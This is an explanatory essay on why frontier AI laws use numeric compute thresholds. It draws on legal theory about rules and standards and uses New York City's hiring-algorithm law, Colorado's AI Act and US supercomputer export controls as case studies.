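# Rules and Standards in AI Legislation: Why Frontier AI Laws Use Numeric Thresholds

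## Rules, standards and the cost of deciding in advance

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, usually called frontier models, and the companies that build them. Each law must specify which models or companies it covers, and most use a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and SB 53, a California statute of 2025, uses 10^26. The drafters could instead have written a description, such as "models that could help someone cause mass casualties", and left a regulator or a court to decide which models fit it.

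Legal scholars call a numeric threshold a rule and a descriptive test a standard. They have compared the two for decades, mostly in laws on speed limits, pollution and negligence, and economists joined them in the 1970s. Much of the resulting theory is about who bears the cost of deciding what a law means, when they bear it, and how often. The theory applies to AI laws with little change.

### One speed limit, written two ways

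Russell Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) explains the difference between rules and standards with a pair of traffic laws. One sets a limit of 65 miles per hour, so a driver's speed alone determines whether they broke the law. The other requires people to drive no faster than is reasonable. To enforce it, a judge or jury has to find out what the road, traffic and weather were like and then decide whether the driver's speed was reasonable in those conditions.

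A rule is a legal command whose content lawmakers settle before people act. The content of a standard is settled after people act, normally by the official or court that applies it. A driver can check whether she is obeying a speed limit by reading the road sign and her speedometer, but under a standard she has to guess how a court would judge her driving. Legal certainty means being able to know one's legal position before acting, and in EU law it is also a general principle that courts enforce.

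Few laws are pure rules or pure standards. Korobkin treats the two forms as the ends of a spectrum and shows how a law can drift along it in both directions. Exceptions move a rule towards the standard end only when nobody can foresee them. Suppose that a divorcing mother gets custody of the children unless she is addicted to drugs. The exception makes the law more complicated, but a competent lawyer can still tell the parents in advance who will get custody, leaving aside disputes about what "addicted" means. Exceptions that judges invent as they go along are harder to foresee. If courts occasionally excuse a driver who sped to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit of 65 remains a rule, though an impure one. If they excuse drivers often and for many different reasons, the posted limit is a poor guide to how a case will end, and the law has become a standard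 whatever its wording.

Precedent moves a law the opposite way, from standard toward rule. Suppose a statute obliges landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court holds that a flat without heating is uninhabitable. If later courts treat that decision as settling the matter for every unheated flat, the standard now contains a small rule, though leaks and insects may still call for judgment. Courts can also narrow a standard by listing the facts that count. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court refused to enforce contract clauses that excuse a service provider from its own negligence where they offend public policy, and it named six characteristics that bear on the question. A clause with none of the six is safe, but the court gave no weights for judging the rest, so the parties still have to guess.

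A rebuttable presumption falls between a rule and a standard. Like a rule, it ties a legal conclusion to a stated fact. But the affected party can disprove that conclusion with evidence about its own case, which an official has to weigh much as under a standard. If no rebuttal ever succeeds, companies will treat the presumption as a rule, but if many companies try and officials have no settled criteria, it amounts to a standard with the burden of proof on the company. The EU chose this form for its 10^25 threshold.

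In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Louis Kaplow, an economist and lawyer at Harvard, goes further and distinguishes rules from standards by how much of the law's content people can know before they act, regardless of its wording. He compares a law that lists the substances nobody may release into the water supply with a law that forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide which ones those are. The second law is worded as a standard, but if everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of how dangerous each substance is, companies can look up the answer in the study, and the law works almost exactly like the list. On this view, a regulator that publishes detailed guidance under a vague statute has turned part of it into a rule.

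### What each form costs

Later economic work on the subject generally starts from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which compares the two forms' costs and their effects on people's conduct.

Rules take more work to write than standards. The work of settling a law's content in advance is called its promulgation cost. In Korobkin's example, legislators choosing a speed limit have to consider a car at 75 miles per hour in dry daylight, the same car in rain, a faster one on a dry road, and any other situations they can imagine. Legislators who write "reasonable speed" can skip most of this.

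Standards cost more than rules once the law is in force. People who want to obey a standard may have to work to find out what it requires. Korobkin's example is a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near a residential area. If the law permits dumping "where reasonable", the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of other disposal methods before its lawyers can predict whether dumping would be legal. Officials and courts applying a rule need only establish whether the triggering fact occurred, but under a standard they must establish the facts, usually more of them, and then decide what those facts amount to in law. The law's application cost is the total of these later expenses for companies and officials. Administrability is how cheaply and consistently officials can apply the law.

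Legislators bear the cost of writing a law once, while companies, officials and courts bear the cost of applying it in every case. Which form is cheaper overall therefore depends on the number of cases. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, but that work is done once, whereas under a standard a thousand adjudicators facing the same dispute must each work out the same outcome from the same facts. The extra work of writing a rule is wasted if the dispute comes up only twice.

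The cases also have to resemble one another. If they differ in many relevant ways, lawmakers would need many rules to get them right, where a single standard would do. The cases also have to stay similar over time. Korobkin imagines a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it is right in the first year and wrong in the second, so lawmakers have to spend more to write a new one, whereas a standard that requires cost-justified precautions needs no amendment.

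Finally, Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can more easily find out how a rule applies to something they are thinking of doing. A standard that would produce excellent decisions in court does little good if the people it governs cannot work out beforehand what those decisions would be.

Several of these points are older than Kaplow's article. He credits points about legal costs and behaviour to two earlier economic analyses, Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and a 1983 article by Colin Diver, whose tests for a well-made rule come up below.

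The part of the argument that concerns legal costs fits into one line of algebra. The notation here is not Kaplow's, whose own model is richer, and it keeps only the costs described so far. Let P be promulgation cost, a the cost of legal advice in one case, e the cost of adjudicating one case, and q the share of cases that go to adjudication. The letters R and S mark the rule and the standard. Over n cases the rule costs P_R + n(a_R + q·e_R) and the standard costs P_S + n(a_S + q·e_S). The rule is therefore cheaper when

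```
n > (P_R − P_S) / [(a_S − a_R) + q(e_S − e_R)]
```

The numerator is the extra expense of writing the rule, and the denominator is what the rule saves each time somebody applies the law.

In an invented example, a rule costs $5 million to write and a standard costs $1 million. Advice costs $20,000 per case under the rule and $200,000 under the standard. One case in ten reaches adjudication, which costs $200,000 under the rule and $2 million under the standard. The rule therefore costs $4 million more to write but saves an average of $360,000 per case, half on advice and half on adjudication, so it breaks even after about 11 cases.

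| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.2m | $3.0m |
| 11 | $5.44m | $5.40m |
| 12 | $5.48m | $5.8m |
| 50 | $7.0m | $21.0m |

The break-even number of cases depends heavily on q, the share of cases that reach adjudication. It doubles to about 22 if none do and falls below four if half do. Korobkin points out that q tends to be lower under a rule, because people who can predict the outcome of a dispute settle it, so a formula that uses the same q for rules and standards is slightly biased against rules. The break-even also depends on what counts as a case. For the provision that defines whom a law applies to, n includes everyone who has to check whether the law covers them, even companies that find it does not.

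Change over time is more damaging to the case for a rule. If the subject changes so fast that legislators have to rewrite the rule three times, at full price each time, they spend $20 million in total, and the break-even point rises from 11 cases to 53 with the other figures unchanged. For a technology that changes every year, this total may be the most important number in the calculation, and it depends on how much each revision costs.

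Legal advice does not always cost more under a standard, either. Korobkin notes that a manufacturer whose duty is to do what others in its trade do can often meet that duty more cheaply than it could master a complicated rule, because it already knows what its competitors do. The formula's usual result depends on standards that require people to weigh costs and benefits in a field where custom has not yet settled the answer.

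### Misfits, and where they come from

Both forms often reach the wrong result, though the comparison so far has assumed otherwise. A law is over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The 65 limit is over-inclusive when it catches a skilled driver at 70 on an empty road in good light, and under-inclusive when it lets through a tired one at 60 in fog. Richard Posner, Ehrlich's co-author and by then a federal appeals judge, traces this crudeness in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (2010) to the facts a rule leaves out: traffic, weather, time of day, emergencies, and the driver's skill. Lawmakers leave them out on purpose, because every fact they add makes the rule less simple and clear.

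Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* offers three tests for judging a legal text. A text is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a concrete situation without excessive effort. It is congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted, and only this test concerns misfit. Diver applies the tests to a 1959 US Federal Aviation Administration rule that barred pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turned 60. He supposes the policymaker's true aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He then writes the law in three ways.

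One version is the rule as it stood, with an age limit of 60. It is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should go on flying and may let some fly who should not. Another version bars any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". It is short and close to the aim, at least if people take "unreasonable" to mean inefficient. But readers will interpret it in widely different ways, and the single judgment it calls for may hide dozens of smaller ones. The last version consists of tables that list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements. It is objective and perhaps accurate, but very hard to use.

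Diver doubts that drafters can avoid these tradeoffs. If they soften the age limit with an exception for robust sixty-year-olds, they have to define "robust". They can write "reasonably healthy", which is opaque, or require the pilot to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, which has little to do with flying, or bring back the tables. Each change that improves one quality of the rule worsens another. Transparency alone is worth little, since a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly clear but unrelated to their ability to fly.

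It would be natural to conclude that misfit is the price of deciding in advance. Kaplow argues that this runs two choices together. One is how much detail the law takes into account, which he calls its precision. The other is when that detail enters, before people act or afterwards. Diver's pilots make it possible to fill in all four combinations:

| | Content settled before anyone acts (rule) | Content settled afterwards (standard) |
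|---|---|---|
| **Few facts count** | Nobody may fly after age 60 | A court decides afterwards what age was too old, and looks at nothing but age |
| **Many facts count** | Tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on | A court weighs everything about the pilot's health and record |

People who complain that rules are crude are usually comparing a simple rule (the top left cell) with a complex standard (the bottom right cell), which differ in both detail and timing. The misfits come from considering few facts, as in the top row, so a court that looked only at age would produce the same misfits as the age limit. Kaplow adds that real adjudicators seldom consider as much detail as the bottom right cell assumes. In an ordinary negligence suit over a modest sum, nobody commissions extensive expert studies. A tax code, which is among the most rule-like kinds of law, draws far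 finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax a person ought to pay.

The point is logically sound, but it assumes that lawmakers know which facts matter when they write the rule. Richard Posner notes that one weakness of rules is that they exclude factors whose significance nobody had realised at the time. More detailed tables would not have helped the aviation regulators with a risk that doctors discovered ten years later, but a court applying an "unreasonable risk" standard could have taken it into account. So some misfit does come from timing, and it increases as knowledge grows faster. Kaplow's separation holds almost completely in a settled field, but in a new one, part of the detail that a better rule would need does not exist yet.

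The break-even formula can account for misfit by subtracting a term, h, from the saving per case. Here h is the average loss per case from the rule's misclassifications, in excess of the loss from the standard's. With the invented figures, an h of $100,000 cuts the saving from $360,000 to $260,000 and raises the break-even from 11 cases to about 15. If h exceeds $360,000, the rule never breaks even, because each new case adds to its disadvantage. h is negative if the standard causes larger losses than the rule, which Kaplow's point about behaviour suggests may happen when people obey the rule but ignore or misread the standard.

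In this literature, timing can also mean whether a government intervenes before harm occurs or punishes the people responsible afterwards. Richard Posner finds the case for prevention strong where an activity could cause a catastrophe, because threats of liability never deter everyone and a company that has caused an enormous loss will seldom have the money to pay for it. He sees only a loose connection between prevention and rules. The ban on selling illegal drugs is a flat rule, but the state enforces it almost entirely after the fact. Regulators test legal drugs for safety and efficacy in advance, and those tests take a great deal of judgment. The risk of disaster therefore gives a lawmaker a good reason to act early, but not in itself a reason to use a numeric threshold.

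### People who never ask, and firms that know more than the regulator

The formula assumes that everyone pays for legal advice. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, the law professor Eric Posner (not Ehrlich's co-author) restates Kaplow's model by sorting people into three groups. Some will not find out what the law is, whether it is a rule or a standard. Others will look up a rule, since it is written in the code, but will not pay someone to read case law and predict how a court would apply a standard. The third group will take advice in both situations.

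The break-even number of cases depends on who takes legal advice. If nobody does, only adjudication costs remain, and with the invented figures the break-even is about 22 cases. If people look up a rule but ignore a standard, they spend $20,000 on advice under the rule and nothing under the standard, so on legal costs alone the break-even rises to 25. But the rule also improves conduct most in this group, because these people know nothing about the standard when they act. If their better precautions are worth $100,000 a case, the break-even falls to about 15. The legislature needs to know what fraction of the population falls into each group. A large company with a legal department will usually take advice under either form, so the original formula applies to it.

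Posner then uses this list of unknowns to criticize the model itself. To choose between a rule and a standard, the legislature must estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of advice, and the probability and size of accidents with and without informed people. If it held hearings thorough enough to supply all that, it would learn what the law ought to say and might as well enact the rule. If it wants to save money on hearings, it must first decide how much study the decision deserves, which itself requires study, and so on without end. Posner still thinks models can usefully direct attention to things nobody can measure exactly, but he thinks this problem makes the theory a poor description of how lawmakers behave. In his account, legislatures mostly imitate, codifying custom or copying earlier statutes, some of them foreign. Richard Posner, writing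 about the related choice between agencies and courts, says more bluntly that no competent student of regulation believes economic advantage has mainly decided that choice. The formula is therefore more useful for judging a law than for explaining why a legislature passed it.

The formula's other gap is its assumption that anyone can buy information. In *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, Maciej Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) study regulators who do not know each firm's compliance costs and cannot find them out directly. Their example is bank capital. A bank that holds high rather than low capital makes the banking system safer but bears the cost itself, and only the bank knows whether that cost is high or low. The benefit to society is larger than the low cost and smaller than the high one, so ideally only the low-cost banks would hold high capital.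 Because the regulator cannot tell which banks those are, it must set one requirement for all.

Under a rule, the regulator has to choose using only its prior beliefs about banks' costs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that high capital is worth $10 million per bank to the public and costs a low-cost bank $4 million and a high-cost bank $16 million. Requiring high capital then produces a net gain of $6 million for each low-cost bank and a net loss of $6 million for each high-cost bank, so the regulator should require it if it believes that more than half of the banks are low-cost.

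Under a standard, the regulator announces only that banks must take due care. The banks, which know roughly what it wants, choose their capital levels. The regulator learns something about their costs from these choices and uses it to set the actual requirement. Banks that did too much have then wasted money, and banks that did too little must retrofit, which costs more than getting it right at the start. When there are many banks and none is large, the regulator can often learn enough to justify these losses. The standard is more valuable when the regulator was more uncertain at the outset.

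The result changes when one firm is big enough to influence the outcome. A single bank with the low cost of $4 million, for which retrofitting later would cost $11 million, can hold little capital and wait. It knows that by the time the regulator looks, raising the capital will cost more than the public benefit of $10 million, so a regulator that cares about total welfare will not require it. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the regulator does better in this case to move first and fix the requirement in a rule, because no one can manipulate a rule by acting early. They expect most real industries to fall somewhere between the two situations, and an industry with a handful of leading developers is closer to the single bank than to many small ones. Their model leaves out the costs of writing and advice that Kaplow emphasizes, and it assumes perfect enforcement of rules, so it corrects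 his account but cannot replace it. It adds that a regulator can learn from how firms behave under a standard, provided that each firm is too small to sway the regulator's decision through its own behavior.

### Training compute, and what a coverage test does

Thresholds in frontier AI laws are set in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of text or other data, called a token, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its next prediction a little better. This takes multiplications and additions on decimal numbers, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training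 a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, a little over the European threshold.

If all eight billion people on earth did one calculation per second without sleeping, they would need about 40 million years to complete 10^25 operations. An AI chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, the order of magnitude of a high-end chip of the early 2020s, would take some 317 years, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take under twelve days. Real training runs take longer, since chips spend much of the time below their peak speed. Reaching 10^26 operations, ten times as many, would take the same 10,000 chips about 116 days at full speed. Compute in this sense is the total number of operations, like the distance a car has covered. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in operations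 per second, because the abbreviations are nearly the same.

Training compute is a candidate for a rule partly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the size of the model and the data, and can keep a tally while training runs. Once everybody agrees on what to count, there is also little room to argue about whether the total is above or below 10^25. In Diver's terms, training compute is transparent and fairly accessible. Its congruence is an open question, because it measures what went into a model, and the laws are concerned with what the model can do.

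These statutes usually put the number in the coverage test, the part of the law that decides which models or companies it applies to. The duties, which set out what those companies must do, are a separate part. In the sentence "a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm", the words before "must" are the coverage test and the words after it are the duty. Here the coverage test is a rule and the duty is a standard, but drafters can choose either form for each part. A traffic law could require lorries above a certain weight to drive at a reasonable speed, or it could require "dangerously heavy" lorries to keep below 55.

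The division limits the cost argument for companies above the line. A company well below the line can tell from its own records that it owes nothing. A company above it saves only the expense of finding out that it is covered. If its duty is to take reasonable care, it still has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what that means, and the regulator still has to judge the result. Errors in a coverage test also matter more than errors in a single duty. A company can argue about a duty that fits it badly, but an error in the coverage test either subjects a company to every obligation in the statute or exempts it from all of them.

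## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: coverage decided by a description

New York City regulated one kind of AI before any frontier AI law existed, and it used no numeric threshold. Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021, covers software that employers use to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion, such as a program that scores CVs. These systems are far smaller than frontier models, but the law is a useful comparison because its coverage test is a standard. It applies to tools that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" (statutory definition, quoted in Inside Privacy, *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, 2023). The tool must also issue a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation.

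The duties are much more precise. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group. For a tool that selects candidates, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, gives the example of a tool that advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one has still complied, though other discrimination laws apply to it. This reverses the usual arrangement in frontier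 AI laws, where a number decides coverage and the duties are often standards.

### How the agency filled in the phrase

The department had to explain what "substantially assist or replace" meant. It published draft rules in September and December 2022, held a public hearing on each, twice postponed the start of the law, and adopted the final rule in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July. The city therefore did the work of specifying the law's coverage before enforcing it, but did so after enactment and through an agency.

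Under the final rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "substantially assist". Suppose an employer gives a CV-scoring tool 40% of the weight in its decisions, the interview 35% and references 25%. The law covers the tool because it has more weight than either the interview or the references. If the employer cuts the tool's weight to 34% and raises the interview's to 41%, the law no longer applies, though the score still settles many close cases. An employer could also keep the original weights and argue that the interview and references are a single criterion, human assessment, worth 60%.

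*New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that employers can properly say the city's law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role in a decision. It also describes state bills meant to close this gap.

In Kaplow's terms, the department had turned part of a standard into a rule. But the new test depends on how much weight a manager gave to a score. Nobody outside the company can measure that the way police measure a driver's speed, and a manager who reads the score alongside a CV may never have put a figure on it. When a California working group later proposed criteria for choosing thresholds in frontier AI laws, one was that outsiders can check coverage. In New York each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

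### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers were complying. They randomly selected 391 employers from a list of 511 they had compiled, most of which had recently hired Cornell University graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students found and discarded anything that was not a real audit report or notice. With Consumer Reports, they also emailed employers and obtained two more audit reports that the students had missed.

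They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

Wright and colleagues reject reading these figures as a compliance rate of about 5%, because an employer may have published nothing for many reasons. It may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may still be looking for an auditor, or its lawyers may have advised it to keep an audit private. It may also have sent its notices by email or put its documents somewhere the students did not look. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but outsiders cannot tell which from their websites. Wright and colleagues call this condition "null compliance", in which outsiders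 can count the employers that comply but not those that do not.

The number of employers that the law covers is unknown. If only 14 of the 267 employers with New York jobs used a covered tool, all of them had published an audit, but if 140 did, only a tenth had. Surveys show that hiring software is widespread, but they cannot establish how many employers are covered, because the law can cover one employer and not another that uses the same model, depending on how much each relies on it.

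The replies to the emails suggest that the definition mattered. Of the 26 firms that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is weak evidence about employers in general, since the firms chose whether to reply, and a firm that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to tell Consumer Reports. But some published documents support the same conclusion. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to put an employer outside the definition.

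The low counts are weak evidence about, for example, warehouse or retail hiring, because employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints from the public to enforce the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused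 of the violation. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, but the test calls suggest that the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells such audits and so gains from stricter enforcement, point out that the department had picked the companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit. These employers had in effect accepted that the law might cover them. The 17 potential violations therefore concern duties that the law spells out fairly exactly, and we can't infer anything from them about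 employers that published no audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complained, look for violators beyond those named in complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

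Sources disagree about whether the department could have searched for violators. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the Comptroller's findings, say that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The department's own explanation, a lack of resources, fits the second account better.

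### Who paid, and whether the wording was to blame

Employers bore most of the burden of applying the law, and part of it fell on them even if the law turned out not to cover them. DLA Piper calls the question of coverage "highly fact-specific" and advises employers to list all their hiring software with a lawyer's help and analyze how they weigh each tool's output in practice. Some employers avoided the question by giving up the tools. One firm told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for New York jobs, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found others that had stopped even though nobody was enforcing the law. Job seekers also lost time. Students who failed to find a notice had clicked through 17 pages on average, and those who failed to find an audit report had clicked through 19.

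Officials spent very little because almost no cases reached adjudication. In the break-even formula this is a saving, but it left New York employers without the decided cases from which people learn what a standard means, as the landlords do in Korobkin's example of the "habitable" flat. With no case law to correct a generous reading of the definition, each employer's own view of whether the law covered it stood.

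Weak enforcement might explain the low counts even if the definition were clear. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and the law does not specify whether a violation is a tool, an applicant or a job posting. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the top rate. Publishing a bad audit can cost far more. US regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and a company that publishes such a figure gives evidence to private plaintiffs and to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints. Even an employer that is certain the law covers it may therefore prefer not to publish an audit.

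The published audits fit this explanation. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Several of the auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues say that these findings are consistent with employers publishing only flattering results, though they do not prove it. The clients that declined to post knew that the law covered them, so its definition was not what stopped them.

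So the wording cannot explain everything, and nobody can say how much it does explain without knowing how many employers the law covers. The wording and the weak enforcement also make each other worse. If the law covered every employer above a certain size, an official could check a list of those employers for any with no audit on their websites. Under the actual definition, a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, so the official must first investigate how each company without one makes its hiring decisions. An agency that is short of staff will seldom do that. Larger fines would give employers a stronger reason to publish, but they would not make violators easier to identify.

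Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to file their audits in a common repository. Their coverage test is still a description, but it does not depend on the company's internal decision process. Outsiders would still have to find out who runs such software. A numeric threshold would have the same weakness if only the regulated company could observe the quantity it was based on.

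The city may soon provide better evidence on how much enforcement matters. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In September 2026 the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash under the city's delivery-worker laws. If it puts the same effort into hiring tools and the definition doesn't change, a sharp rise in published audits would suggest that weak enforcement was the main obstacle.

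### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado also chose a description, and rewrote it before the original took effect. Its 2024 Act applied to AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, "consequential decisions" about matters such as employment. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a substantial factor as one that an AI system generates, that assists in making the decision, and that can alter its outcome. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026. In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it, and a federal court stayed enforcement. In May the governor signed a replacement, as National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) recounts. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision. According to Ogletree Deakins, an employers'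 law firm, the output must now be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, which the firm considers a higher bar than the old one. Coverage under the old wording depended on what a system could do to a decision, while under the new wording it depends on what the system did, which a company will often find harder to know in advance. The legislature also made rulemaking mandatory where it had been optional, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes, so the attorney general has to fill in some of the details. He published draft rules in August 2026, and at the October hearing people were still asking when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reported in mid-November that the replacement was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but that the stay would continue until the court ruled on xAI's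 request for a preliminary injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the attorney general adopts the final rules.

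## Numbers the executive can change: supercomputer export controls and Executive Order 14110

In two federal cases, officials could change a numeric threshold without a new vote by Congress, whereas New York's consumer department had to interpret a phrase in a city law. Starting in the early 1990s, the Commerce Department used such a threshold to control exports of fast computers, and it raised the threshold seven times in eight years. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, set a threshold for AI training and told the same department to keep it current.

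### The supercomputer line

The United States required exporters to get a licence for computers above a certain speed, because the same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's specifications with a formula called composite theoretical performance. Thresholds in AI laws, by contrast, are set in total operations. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all built by American firms, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's (2006) report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992.

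From 1996 the threshold also depended on the destination. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and buyers in Iran or North Korea could get almost nothing. In tier 3, a group that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, whether a buyer needed a licence depended on the computer's speed. The table shows the general supercomputer threshold up to 1996 and the threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 after that.

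| Threshold (MTOPS) | In force from | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | 1992 | 1 to 2 years |
| 1,500 | 24 February 1994 | 23 months |
| 7,000 | 25 January 1996 | 42 months |
| 12,300 | 3 August 1999 | 6 months |
| 20,000 | 1 February 2000 (announced) | 8 months |
| 28,000 | 13 October 2000 | 3 months |
| 85,000 | 19 January 2001 | 13 months |
| 190,000 | 5 March 2002 | 50 months |

Most of the dates come from Commerce's rules, starting with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994). The series ends on 24 April 2006, when Commerce switched to a different unit. Between 1994 and 2002 the threshold doubled every 14 months on average. The thresholds after 195 lasted a median of 13 months, though the 28,000 threshold lasted only 98 days.

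### How ordinary computers caught up

A value that lasted a long time had not necessarily stayed accurate. Before the 1996 revision, Commerce and the Defense Department paid for a Stanford University study, whose researchers concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. Officials set the civilian line at 7,000 and left it there until August 1999, about two years after the study expected it to fail. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no data to support its forecast. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, is Congress's auditor.)

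The revisions of 2000 followed the market more closely. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) put the speed of the fastest mass-market processor that August at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers were about to sell one rated at 6,100. The industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so the administration set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1994.

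An outdated threshold mostly catches harmless sales. In fiscal year 1995, when the threshold was still 1,500, Commerce approved 395 export licences and denied one. After the 1996 revision, applications fell from 459 a year to 125, though GAO warns that the revision may not explain the whole drop.

Buyers could also avoid the licence requirement by importing many small, cheap computers and linking them, because the requirement applied to each machine separately. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the threshold at the time. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The State Department thought clusters made control futile, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster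 could not do everything a single fast computer could.

Commerce and GAO also disagreed about what "widely available" meant. Commerce held that requiring a licence achieves nothing once anyone can buy the machine. GAO replied in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and that their few Japanese and German competitors worked under similar controls, so tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restriction. On this evidence, the computers that exceeded the 1996 threshold were largely sold by American firms. Commerce called GAO's idea of foreign availability a Cold War concept. The spread of clusters strengthened Commerce's position after 1999, because a country no longer needed a foreign supplier of supercomputers.

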